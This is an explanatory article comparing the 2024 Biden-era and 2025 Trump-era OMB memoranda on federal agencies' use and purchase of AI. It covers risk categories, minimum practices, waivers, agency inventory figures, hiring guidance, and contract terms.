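# US federal rules for using and buying AI: the 2024 Biden memos and the 2025 Trump memos compared

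## What are the four memos, and whom do they bind?

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, supervises how US federal agencies spend money and run themselves. Between March 2024 and April 2025 it issued four memoranda on artificial intelligence (AI), two under President Biden and two under President Trump. Each Trump memo rescinded and replaced a Biden one. The use memos, M-24-10 and its successor M-25-21, govern how agencies may use AI, and the acquisition memos, M-24-18 and its successor M-25-22, govern how they buy it.

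| Memo | Date | Title |
|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 | 28 March 2024 | Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence |
| M-24-18 | 24 September 2024 | Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government |
| M-25-21 | 3 April 2025 | Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust |
| M-25-22 | 3 April 2025 | Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government |

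### What an OMB memo does

OMB has separate arms for budget, management and reviewing legislation. The management arm handles areas such as procurement and information policy, and it regularly instructs agencies by memo. Most of these memos are not about AI. The White House list for 2026, for example, includes memos on reopening closed departments and on changing the government's encryption.

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, call such documents "intermediate instruments". These documents turn the principles in an executive order into steps that officials can follow. The steps must be specific enough for OMB to check, but general enough to suit both an agency that uses AI to detect invasive bullfrogs and one that uses it to estimate a veteran's risk of suicide.

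The memos bind only agencies. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) states in footnote 4 that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public". A person who loses a benefit because of a faulty model therefore gets no right to sue from the memo and would have to rely on some other law. The footnote is part of a severability clause, which is meant to keep the rest of the memo in force if a court blocks one provision, so OMB evidently thought a lawsuit possible. M-25-21 sets no fine or similar penalty for an agency that ignores the rules, but OMB can demand reports and hold accountability reviews, and an agency must stop any high-risk use that lacks the required safeguards.

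The memos also don't directly bind companies that sell AI to the government. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), binding a contractor usually requires a provision in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the body of rules for federal contracts, or in an agency's own rules.

The memos use a broad definition of "agency". It covers executive and military departments, government corporations, and also independent regulatory agencies, which Trump's first-term order on government AI left out. It excludes the Government Accountability Office, the Federal Election Commission, the governments of Washington, D.C. and the territories, and government-owned laboratories that contractors operate. Some duties apply only to the 24 large agencies named in the Chief Financial Officers Act.

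### The statutes and orders behind the memos

The legal chain starts in Trump's first term. On 3 December 2020 Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which set nine principles for AI in government. Agencies were to:

- obey the law and respect American values when they use AI
- use it where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks
- make sure that it works well for its intended task
- protect it against attack and misuse
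- make its workings and results clear enough for experts and users to follow
- define who is responsible for what, and keep records
- test it regularly against these principles
- tell Congress and the public how they use it
- answer for putting the right safeguards in place

The order also introduced the use case inventory, a yearly public list of how each agency uses AI. No president has rescinded the order, and Trump presented his July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, as building on it.

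In the same month, Congress passed the AI in Government Act of 2020, which required OMB to write a guidance memo for agencies, with public input, and to address bias and "any unintended consequences" of government AI. Two years later OMB still had not produced it. Congress repeated the instruction in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 and, as Friedler and Selbst recount, added that the guidance should draw on the principles of Order 13960. Biden's Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, was much broader than the earlier measures. Part of it required OMB to set minimum risk management practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety.

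A president can revoke an executive order with a signature but needs Congress to repeal a statute. The duties in the use memos therefore differ a good deal in how safe they were from a change of administration:

| Duty | Where it comes from | Could a new president drop it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| OMB guidance on agencies' use of AI | AI in Government Act; Advancing American AI Act | No |
| Agency compliance plans, every two years until 2036 | AI in Government Act | No |
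| Use case inventories | Order 13960, then the Advancing American AI Act | No |
| OMB guidance to align AI contracts with the use memo | Advancing American AI Act | No |
| Chief AI Officers, governance boards, interagency council | Order 14110 and M-24-10; M-25-21 relies on executive orders | Yes |
| The particular minimum practices | Order 14110 and OMB's own drafting | Yes, though Congress did ask for guidance on bias and unintended consequences |

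Rescinding M-24-10 without replacing it would have left OMB where it was in 2022, without guidance that Congress had ordered. But the statutes mostly require paperwork, so Trump could keep or discard the safeguards and the officials who run the system.

### From the Biden memos to the Trump memos

OMB issued M-24-10 five months after Order 14110, and M-24-18 six months after that. Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, but the memos stayed in effect because the revocation did not undo what agencies had already done under the order. Three days later he signed Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which gave OMB 60 days to revise and reissue both memos, Government Technology reported. This was a milder instruction than cancelling them.

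The 60-day deadline passed on 24 March. OMB dated the replacements 3 April and published them on 7 April, so agencies worked under Biden's memos for the first ten weeks of the new administration. Brookings wrongly gives the issue date as 15 April. The error matters a little because the deadlines in M-25-21 run from its date of issue, so agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document their safeguards.

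### The machinery that both pairs share

Every agency must have a Chief AI Officer, a post that Biden created. At least 57 agencies had filled it by July 2024, according to Brookings. In M-25-21, OMB gave agency heads 60 days to retain their officer or name one. The officer promotes AI within the agency, advises its head, oversees compliance with the use memo, maintains the inventory and tracks the riskier uses. The officer must hold senior executive rank in large agencies and at least grade 14 on the civil service scale elsewhere. An agency may give the job to an existing official, such as its chief information officer, if that person has significant expertise in AI.

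Large agencies also need an AI governance board. The deputy secretary or an equivalent official chairs it, the Chief AI Officer is vice-chair, and its members must include people responsible for budget, legal advice, cybersecurity, privacy and civil rights, among others. An agency can use an existing body as its board. OMB convenes and chairs the Chief AI Officer Council, which coordinates AI work across the government and circulates templates and technical resources. Under M-25-21, the council lapses in April 2030 unless OMB's director extends it.

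The public sees how agencies govern AI mainly through the documents they publish. In a compliance plan, an agency explains how it will meet the use memo or declares that it neither uses nor expects to use covered AI. The first plans under M-25-21 were due on 30 September 2025, along with public AI strategies from the large agencies. Agencies also publish an inventory of their AI use cases at least once a year. Under Biden, OMB had agencies report in each inventory the risks they had found and the steps they had taken to address them. In 2025, Friedler and Selbst could not yet tell whether Trump's OMB would keep asking for that information.

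### What falls outside

Both memos on AI use exclude AI that is part of a national security system, roughly the systems that serve intelligence, military command and weapons. Separate policies govern those systems. For their other systems, the intelligence agencies do not have to apply the minimum practices or publish inventories, although OMB encourages them to adopt the practices. The Defense Department does not have to list its individual uses, but outside national security systems it must follow the minimum practices like other departments.

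The use memos exclude some activities regardless of which agency carries them out. They do not cover rules that an agency writes for private AI, the development of general testing standards, or research not aimed at a particular government application. They also do not cover an agency's examination of a product whose maker is under investigation. In OMB's example, the memo does not apply when an agency checks whether a tool breaks the law, but it does apply when the agency uses the same tool to assess somebody else.

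Otherwise, the memos cover a wide range of systems. Both memos on AI use take their definition of AI from the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, and OMB added that no system is too simple to count. The definition therefore includes a set of logistic regressions that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to score patients' risks, even though logistic regression is a statistical method far older than modern AI. It excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

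### A fundamental shift, or the same DNA?

The administration presented the new pair as a break. In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), it announced that the policies "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction from the prior Administration". It described Biden's approach as risk-averse and its own as "forward-leaning", and it promised an end to unnecessary restrictions on American AI. It also gave more concrete reasons:

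- Chief AI Officers would become "change agents and AI advocates" instead of overseers of bureaucracy.
- A single "high-impact" category would mark the uses that need extra care, where M-24-10 had two.
- Accountability for AI would follow the existing process for government IT, without new layers of approval.
- Agencies would buy American AI where they could, and would face fewer reporting duties when they bought.

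In the White House announcement, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for the government's slow adoption of AI.

Most early commentators thought the 2025 memos were less new than that. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, described them as "largely pursuing the same goals" as Biden's. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote that they "share the same DNA". Brookings found the continuity more striking than the change. All of them pointed to provisions that had survived, chiefly the Chief AI Officers and the duty to manage the risks of consequential uses. Brookings also cited the council, the boards and the inventories, and traced the approach back to Order 13960.

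The IAPP noted that the 2025 memos no longer emphasized environmental effects and algorithmic bias, and Brookings noted that the list of sensitive uses no longer covered election infrastructure or copying a person's likeness without consent. Dennis Hirsch, a law professor at Ohio State University, told the IAPP that important things were missing but that there was "more overlap than I expected". Friedler and Selbst later argued similarly, in more detail, that the governance structure stayed largely the same and that the biggest changes were the lower priority of bias and equity and a more explicit turn to risk regulation.

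Each side has some reason to favor its own reading. A new administration gains from announcing a break, and Friedler had contributed to the Biden memo whose legacy the article defends. Some of the overlap is also weak evidence of what Trump's OMB wanted, because Congress required the inventories and compliance plans. OMB's decision to keep the Chief AI Officers and the minimum practices is stronger evidence, since it could have dropped both.

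In the spring of 2025, people could compare the memos' texts but could not yet say how agencies would behave. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the memos as a refinement of existing policy. But Anex-Ries told MeriTalk that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, might already be using AI in ways that broke many of the core requirements.

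### Where the memos stand in December 2026

As far as the public record shows, M-25-21 and M-25-22 are both still in force and unamended. As of July 2026, the White House list of OMB memoranda ran to M-26-15 of 24 June and contained no replacement for either. The closest thing to an addition is M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025), which concerns large language models. OMB wrote it to complement M-25-22, and it expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

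The presidential documents of 2026 do not appear to have replaced the OMB memos. Trump signed Order 14409, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June, but OMB had not reissued either memo by the last entry in its list three weeks later. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 followed on 5 June. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), it rescinds and replaces NSM-25, Biden's memorandum on AI in national security. It governs military and intelligence work, most of which the OMB memos had left to other policies from the start.

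The third, Order 14434 of 29 September, requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official material where the law allows. EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban ‘AI’ Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that agencies may leave existing rules, presidential measures and contracts unchanged. Trump also asked for draft legislation, due by 28 November, to define the new term. The use memo takes its definition of AI from a statute, so the new name does not by itself change which systems the memo covers.

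The evidence for the months after June is indirect. In August the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for the civil service, advised agencies that certain uses of AI in recruitment probably fall outside the category that needs extra risk management, as FedScoop reported in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). This advice suggests that the category still existed. In October the Department of Homeland Security revised its own AI directive so that its Chief AI Officer may now waive any requirement in it, including those on prohibited uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026).

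## Which AI uses need safeguards, and what must agencies do?

Both memos on AI use exempt most government AI from special safeguards, including a chatbot that an official uses to tidy up an email. The safeguards, called minimum practices, apply when AI plays a major part in a decision that could seriously affect somebody's rights or safety. An agency that cannot apply them must stop using the tool. Which tools need safeguards therefore depends largely on how OMB defined these uses and who decides whether a tool meets the definition.

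### The definitions

M-24-10 has two categories. Biden's OMB director, Shalanda Young (2024), in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, defined them roughly as follows:

- **Rights-impacting AI:** the output is a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or entity, with a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on civil rights, civil liberties or privacy, on equal opportunities (such as equitable access to housing, credit or work), or on access to critical government services.
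- **Safety-impacting AI:** the output produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the climate or environment, critical infrastructure (including voting infrastructure), or strategic assets such as classified information.

In M-25-21, OMB merged the two. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

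- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources

The new category leaves out the climate, the environment and voting infrastructure, and drops the word "equitable" before "access". Otherwise it covers much the same uses as the two old categories, as Friedler and Selbst also concluded.

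Neither memo defines "principal basis". The wording is "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", so AI can presumably share that role with other evidence, such as an official's own reading of a file. M-25-21 adds that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. But according to a footnote, AI can be part of a decision process in a sensitive field without being a principal basis for the decision. Agencies have since relied heavily on this reasoning.

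### The lists of presumed uses

Because the definitions are abstract, both memos also list purposes for which OMB presumes that AI meets them. M-24-10 has 14 safety entries and 14 rights entries, with medical uses on both lists. M-25-21 has one list of 15. Law enforcement, immigration, public benefits, medical care, federal hiring and dangerous machinery appear under both administrations. Trump's OMB removed, among other things:

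- election integrity and voting infrastructure
- the education entry, which included cheating detection, admissions, student monitoring and eligibility for student aid
- industrial emissions and waste
- detection of emotions or deception
- adoption matching, child custody and child protection
- tenant screening, home valuation and credit scoring
- workplace surveillance and time tracking

A use not on the list can be high-impact under the general definition, which still includes education, housing and credit. AI that decided who gets student aid would probably qualify, but the agency now has to identify such uses itself.

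OMB also changed what triggers the presumption. Under M-24-10, it applied whenever an agency used AI to "control or significantly influence" an outcome on the list, and the AI needed safeguards unless the agency showed that it fell outside the definition. Under M-25-21, the presumption applies only to AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision. This is rather circular, since "principal basis" is the hardest part of the definition to settle. An agency can now argue that the presumption never covered a tool with significant influence.

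### The minimum practices

| Practice | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | In realistic conditions; no use if tests don't show the benefits | Yes, with a plan to reduce risks |
| Impact assessment | Purpose, risks and data; no use unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Purpose, data, costs and effects on rights; a named person signs to accept the risk |
| Independent review | Yes | Yes |
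| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review and new tests at least yearly | Ongoing, with testing and periodic human review "where feasible" |
| Operator training | Yes | Yes |
| Human oversight | Yes, with a fail-safe where people can't step in at once | Yes, with a fail-safe when practicable |
| Human review and appeal | Rights-impacting AI only | All high-impact AI, when appropriate |
| Public feedback | Rights-impacting AI: consult affected communities | All high-impact AI: offer a way to comment, where appropriate |
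| Plain-language public notice | Yes | No |
| Notice to people negatively affected | Rights-impacting AI | No |
| Opt-out to a human alternative | Rights-impacting AI, where practicable | No |
| Bias | Rights-impacting AI: find and reduce disparities, including harmful ones that are legal | Address harms such as unlawful discrimination |
| Limited pilots | No exemption in real-world use | Exempt, with conditions |
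| If the agency can't comply | Stop the use | Stop the use |

Some changes tightened the rules. OMB merged the categories, which extended the requirements for appeals and public feedback to uses that affect only safety. The signature is also new, and investigators can use it to identify who signed if something goes wrong.

The opt-out that M-25-21 dropped was already limited. M-24-10 excused agencies from offering it for fraud detection, cybersecurity and criminal investigations, and a Chief AI Officer could waive it if it would cause the agency undue hardship. The loss of the notice requirement probably matters more. M-25-21 keeps the right of appeal, but people who never learn that AI was involved are less likely to use it.

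The pilot exemption could be broad or narrow, because M-25-21 requires a pilot to be "of limited scale and duration" but sets no numerical limit for either. The Chief AI Officer must certify and track each pilot, people should be able to opt in and out when possible, and the agency must still apply the practices where practicable.

### Waivers, determinations and deadlines

An agency can avoid the practices in two main ways. It can waive one or more of them for a covered use, or it can determine that a use on the presumed list doesn't meet the definition, in which case none of them apply.

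OMB left the waiver rules nearly unchanged in 2025. Both memos let the Chief AI Officer waive a required practice only after finding in writing that following it would do more harm than good to people's safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct the agency's critical work. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days, and must confirm each year that the waiver is still valid.

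M-25-21 made determinations much easier. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could make one, based on a risk assessment specific to the system and its context, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, "an appropriate agency official" can make one and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. The Chief AI Officer can overrule it, and reports it to OMB on request. The memo is slightly inconsistent on this point, because the table of deadlines at its end still lists determinations among the items agencies report directly to OMB. Both memos require agencies to publish a summary of each determination and waiver, with reasons.

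M-25-21 therefore controls the smaller exemption more strictly. An official needs a waiver from the Chief AI Officer to skip one test, but can skip every practice by concluding that the tool isn't high-impact and writing to the same officer.

M-24-10 gave agencies about eight months to comply, until 1 December 2024. OMB could extend this once for a particular use, by up to a year, if the agency explained why it couldn't comply and how it was limiting the risks meanwhile. M-25-21 gave agencies a new period of 365 days, which ended on 3 April 2026, and has no procedure for extensions. A use with the longest possible extension under Biden's memo would have had to comply by December 2025, about four months before the new deadline.

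### Did OMB change the policy or only shorten the text?

Friedler and Selbst identify two main changes, a turn to risk regulation and a lower priority for equity. Under risk regulation, an organization manages the risks of a system as a whole, and individuals have fewer rights of their own to exercise. The single category and the loss of the notice and the opt-out are signs of this turn. Equity's lower priority is reflected in the wording of M-25-21, which does not contain the words "equity" or "bias".

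Friedler has a stake in M-24-10, having contributed to it and helped write the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a 2022 White House paper from which the memo took many of its practices and some whole phrases. But the article fairly presents the rival explanation that OMB was mostly cutting repetition. By the article's count, M-24-10 has about 14,700 words and M-25-21 about 9,700. M-24-10 told agencies to monitor all covered AI, then separately to monitor rights-impacting AI for discrimination. Because M-25-21 has only one category, OMB could reasonably drop the second instruction. M-24-10 was also the first memo of its kind and had to explain to agencies how to assess AI, which M-25-21 perhaps did not need to do.

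Looking for each deleted duty elsewhere in M-25-21 helps test this explanation. The memo keeps the general duty to monitor, which mentions violations of civil rights law, but not the notice or the opt-out. M-24-10 also required agencies to compare a model's performance across demographic groups and to check whether it could use other data as a stand-in for race or another protected trait. M-25-21 calls only for a description of any data about protected classes. M-24-10 further required agencies to reduce disparities that led to "harmful bias" or decreased equity, even where no law forbade them. No other passage repeated these duties, so cutting them changed the policy.

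The effect of some cuts is unclear. For example, M-24-10 called for evidence that AI suited the task better than alternative strategies, while M-25-21 calls for a comparison with the agency's existing processes. Friedler and Selbst could not tell whether OMB meant the new wording to change what agencies do.

M-25-21 narrowed the discrimination that agencies must address to unlawful discrimination, and later in April 2025 Trump signed Order 14281, which narrowed the administration's view of what is unlawful. The order rejects disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because it falls much harder on a protected group, even if nobody intended this. Friedler and Selbst argue that the order misstates current law, and they consider disparate impact much more important for algorithms than the theory that covers deliberate unequal treatment. For example, a hiring model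 that learns to mark down graduates of certain colleges may harm one racial group without anyone intending it.

### What agencies reported

GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that 56 agencies listed 3,611 uses in their 2025 inventories and called 445 of them high-impact. In the 2024 inventories, roughly 16% of uses were rights- or safety-impacting, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* The table combines these figures with those from Friedler and Selbst. The Justice Department's 2025 count is estimated from its percentage.

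| Agency | 2024: rights- or safety-impacting | 2025: high-impact |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 145 of 229 (63%) | 215 of 367 (59%) |
| Justice | 140 of 240 (58%) | about 113 of 314 (36%) |
| Health and Human Services | 4 of 271 (1.5%) | 2 of 447 (0.4%) |
| Whole government | about 16% | 445 of 3,611 (12%) |

The total number of AI uses in 2024 is uncertain. GovExec counts 1,757 and concludes that the number has more than doubled since, while Friedler and Selbst count more than 2,000. The larger total fits the other data better. About 16% of uses were covered, which would be about 281 of 1,757, but Veterans Affairs and Justice alone reported 285. If the total was more than 2,000, the number of uses has grown by no more than about 80%.

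The share of covered uses could have fallen without agencies becoming laxer. Many inventory entries are ordinary office tools, including 102 that run on a version of Microsoft's Copilot, and these lower the percentage even if agencies reclassify nothing. This explanation fits the Justice Department less well, because its number of covered uses seems to have fallen while its inventory grew.

Agencies also differed in how seriously they took the practices. In 2024 Veterans Affairs had extensions for almost all its covered uses, but it assessed the remaining ones in detail. For a model that estimates veterans' risk of suicide, it warned that clinicians might rely on the score too much, that bias could distort who gets care, and that the model's performance was declining. Justice took no extensions, so on paper it had the better record of meeting the deadline, but it answered "None" when asked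 for the key risks of every system in use that it had to assess. One of these was ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector with well-known accuracy problems.

In 2025, Health and Human Services (HHS) had more AI uses than any other agency that files an inventory, but it called only two of them high-impact, and neither was in operation yet. FedScoop found that HHS had removed the safeguards label from a system it uses to organize records about children separated from their parents, which it had called safety-impacting a year earlier. HHS now presumed the system to be high-impact but determined that it was not, on the grounds that it only extracts data from notices and its output isn't a principal basis for a decision. HHS made 13 determinations of this kind. It did not apply even the presumption to a planned tool that would make "the first cut at scoring" scholarship essays.

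Some of these tools may not belong in the high-impact category, and FedScoop did not claim that HHS had misclassified them. NASA reported one high-impact use out of 425, which seems less strange for a space agency. The Department of Homeland Security put 23% of its uses in the category, though Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought that it too was using "principal basis" to avoid the safeguards. Outsiders can't tell whether agencies classified their uses correctly, because the published justifications are only about two sentences long. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union complained that agencies don't publish their full analyses, so nobody can check them. HealthLeaders found that HHS's data also left out how it monitors tools for harm, handles appeals and uses public feedback.

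There is even less evidence on whether agencies met the April 2026 deadline. OMB last updated the consolidated inventory on 14 April, eleven days after the deadline, but GovExec's summary doesn't include the number of waivers or of high-impact uses that met the practices in time.

### An example: a tool that assesses job applicants

Suppose an agency buys a tool that reads job applications, scores each candidate and recommends whom to interview. A personnel officer looks at the results and approves them.

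M-24-10 presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening and hiring is rights-impacting. The presumption applies to the tool because its scores significantly influence who gets an interview. The agency must test whether the tool works equally well for different demographic groups, tell rejected applicants if the AI led to their rejection, and offer a human alternative where practicable. The agency is exempt from these requirements only if its Chief AI Officer personally concludes from a risk assessment that the scores are not a principal basis for the decision, and reports this to OMB.

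M-25-21 still lists federal hiring among the AI uses presumed to be high-impact. If an AI tool's scores are a principal basis for hiring decisions, the agency must test the tool, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who use it and give applicants access to human review when appropriate. It doesn't have to notify applicants or let them opt out. If an official decides that the scores are not a principal basis, the official can exempt the tool from these requirements by sending a written note to the Chief AI Officer.

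On 27 August 2026 Scott Kupor (2026), director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), issued advice to agencies in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. It says that AI used to screen, rank or score applicants is typically not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the record and justifies the decision from it. Each score must trace to the agency's adopted scoring plan and the applicant's own answers. OPM consulted OMB, but the advice is OPM's own view, and agencies remain responsible for their determinations.

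OPM wanted agencies to use more AI. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, its chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that agencies had been "overly cautious" and had often treated any AI in hiring as high-impact. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80.

This advice is a defensible reading of M-25-21, even though M-25-21 allows a use to be high-impact despite human oversight, and it closely follows the footnote on decision processes. The test in Kupor's memo is what actually justifies the decision, so oversight alone doesn't exempt a tool. If officials merely approve the AI's output, or repeat its reasons without checking them against the application, the tool is high-impact. A tool is also high-impact if officials rely on scores that nobody can trace.

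It is less convincing as a description of an office with thousands of applications. The exemption requires the official to consider the entire package and be able to reach the same result from the source documents. But the tool saves time largely because officials don't have to read everything so closely. An official who has already seen a low score may also find reasons for it in the file. OPM asks agencies to check that their review controls work as documented, but the agency that wants to use the tool does the checking, and OPM supplies model wording for the determination.

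Anex-Ries made a similar objection in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but warned that a tool can greatly affect an outcome without an agency calling it high-impact. Summaries and recommendations about a candidate "pretty logically" have a large bearing on who gets the job, yet OPM's reading can exempt them from the minimum practices. Anex-Ries and OPM agree that a high-impact label doesn't forbid a tool. An agency could still use a tool with that label in hiring after testing it and assessing its effects.

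## What changed in the rules for buying AI?

An agency that buys AI often can't carry out the minimum practices alone. For example, it can't describe a model's training data unless the vendor supplies the information. Under the acquisition memos, agencies are to secure this help in the contract, when they can still choose another vendor.

In 2025, OMB replaced the Biden administration's 36-page memo, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18, 2024), with the 13-page *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025). The new memo keeps the core contract terms and applies some of them to more purchases. OMB mostly cut detailed rules for particular risks and technologies.

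### Which purchases count

Neither memo applies to intelligence agencies, national security systems or most research. In 2025, OMB kept two other exclusions that matter more for everyday buying.

The first is for common commercial products, which the memos exempt if they are widely available to the public and have substantial uses apart from their AI. An ordinary word processor that suggests text is probably exempt, but one that an agency buys mainly for its AI is not. A chatbot that a company adds to an office suite under an existing contract is a harder case. M-24-18 expressly applied its rules on generative AI to such additions. M-25-22 doesn't mention them, so agencies have to apply the general test.

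The memos also exclude AI that a contractor chooses to use while doing other work, though such use can still affect the public. In OMB's 2024 example, a firm that advises an agency on which roads to build first might use a model to forecast traffic in each neighborhood. M-24-18 suggested that agencies consider asking bidders to report such uses. M-25-22 tells agencies to decide whether circumstances merit requiring disclosure.

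### The terms and how binding they are

Many provisions in both memos are only recommendations, or apply only where practicable. The table shows the strength of the main ones.

| Provision | M-24-18 | M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose a likely rights-, safety- or high-impact use in the solicitation | Must, where practicable | Must, when practicable |
| Test products before choosing one | Must compare general-purpose generative AI; otherwise encouraged | Must, to the greatest extent practicable |
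| Secure compliance with the minimum practices | Must | Must |
| Secure the right to monitor and evaluate regularly | Must, for rights- or safety-impacting AI | Must, for AI contracts generally |
| Keep test data from the vendor | Should, where practicable, for rights- or safety-impacting AI | Should, for AI contracts generally |
| Bar vendors from training commercial models on agency data | Should | Should, for non-public data, unless the agency consents |
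| Guard against vendor lock-in | Must, where relevant and practicable | Must, where applicable |
| Require notice of new AI features | Should | Should consider |
| Require vendors to report serious incidents | Must, as far as practicable, for rights- or safety-impacting AI | No provision |
| Address disclosure of copyrighted training material | Must | No provision |
| Include special terms for generative AI | Must, for general-purpose systems | Playbook promised |
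| Include special terms for biometric systems | Should | Playbook promised |
| Weigh environmental cost | Should consider, for general-purpose generative AI | No provision |
| Prefer American-made AI | No provision | Stated policy, without a procedure |

### From the need to the closeout

When an agency defines its need under M-25-22, it must identify the foreseeable uses of the AI and, as far as practicable, decide whether any is likely to be high-impact. A team from different offices, such as legal, privacy and cybersecurity, must list the risks. M-24-18 called for similar teamwork, but it also required each Chief AI Officer to send OMB a progress report and a coordination plan. OMB dropped both requirements, in line with the White House's promise to reduce reporting duties.

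A footnote could lead buyers to misclassify a tool at this stage. It describes AI as high-impact when its output is "the primary basis" for a decision, but M-25-21's wording is "a principal basis", which presumably lets AI share that role with other evidence. A buyer who relied on the footnote might decide that a tool isn't high-impact because an official's own review counts for more, and then leave out the terms on documentation. If the agency later applied M-25-21 and found that the tool was high-impact, it would need information that the vendor had never agreed to provide. The difference is probably just loose paraphrasing, and M-25-21's wording should prevail because the footnote adopts its meaning.

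Both memos' provisions on market research are mostly advice. M-25-22 encourages agencies to look for companies new to government work and, where practicable, to see products demonstrated in realistic conditions.

M-25-22 requires agencies to tell vendors in the solicitation what documentation a high-impact use will require. It refers to "reasonable" requirements and gives the information needed for an impact assessment as an example. M-24-18 was more specific, listing eight kinds of information that agencies had to consider requesting, including the source of the training data and the system's performance for different demographic groups.

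M-25-22 is stricter than M-24-18 about how agencies choose AI products. It directs agencies to test the products on offer, as far as practicable, before they award any AI contract. M-24-18 required a similar comparison only for general-purpose generative AI and otherwise recommended demonstrations and pilots.

The rules on contract terms changed in both directions:

- **Testing.** In both memos, agencies must use test data that they have defined themselves when they evaluate a system independently. The vendor should not have access to these data, since it could otherwise tune the product to the test. M-25-22 extends this to AI contracts generally. But M-24-18 barred contracts from preventing agencies from disclosing test results, while M-25-22 protects only disclosure within the government.
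- **Agency data.** M-24-18 listed a permanent ban on training commercial models with agency data as a best practice. M-25-22 makes it part of the process that each agency should adopt, and contracts must then follow that process. This makes the ban somewhat firmer, although it now covers only non-public data.
- **Vendor lock-in.** An agency is locked in when switching to another vendor would cost too much. Both memos call for portable data and models, knowledge transfer, rights to code written under the contract, and clear licenses and prices. M-24-18 also opposed fees for moving data out of a cloud service, and contract terms that stop agencies from telling each other what they paid.

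After an agency awards a contract, M-25-22 requires it to authorize the system's operation before deployment and to monitor the system for new risks to privacy and civil rights. Where practicable, the agency should also decide in advance what would make it stop using the system. Once it decides not to extend a contract, it should arrange with the vendor how it will keep or transfer its data. M-24-18 had no separate closeout stage, but its terms on vendor lock-in addressed many of the same issues.

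### What OMB dropped

Under M-24-18, vendors of rights- or safety-impacting AI were to have a process for telling the agency about serious malfunctions within 72 hours, or within another period that suited the severity. Each agency defined what counted as serious. OMB's suggested examples included harm to people's rights, loss of life and disruption of critical infrastructure.

For a chatbot or similar system bought for general use across an agency, M-24-18 required terms under which the vendor would:

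- mark realistic audio, images and video as AI-generated
- document how it trained and evaluated the system
- use best practices to prevent false, violent or illegal output
- try to filter known child sexual abuse material out of the training data
- share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave

The provisions on biometrics recommended, but did not require, that agencies check whether vendors had collected facial and fingerprint data lawfully and whether systems were accurate for different groups. They also recommended that vendors submit facial recognition systems to tests run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) where practicable. The environmental provision was weaker still, since agencies only had to consider a system's energy and water use.

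In M-25-22, OMB promised playbooks on generative AI, biometrics and specialized computing infrastructure, but set no deadline. It described them as support for market research, so they may never contain binding terms. The loss of the special terms matters more for office chatbots than for biometric systems with a high-impact use, because those systems are still subject to the minimum practices and office chatbots usually aren't.

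### American-made AI

The most prominent addition in M-25-22 is a policy to "buy American" and to maximize the use of AI "developed and produced in the United States". M-24-18 had no such preference. OMB didn't define the phrase, set a threshold or explain how much weight an American product should get against a better or cheaper foreign one. It's also unclear whether a model counts if an American company trains it abroad or builds it on a foreign model.

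In 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, tried to write the preference for American AI into a contract clause. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States" and cited M-25-22, which only repeats the problem. The draft also banned AI components that non-US entities made, developed or controlled. CGP (2026), a contractors' association, objected to this approach.

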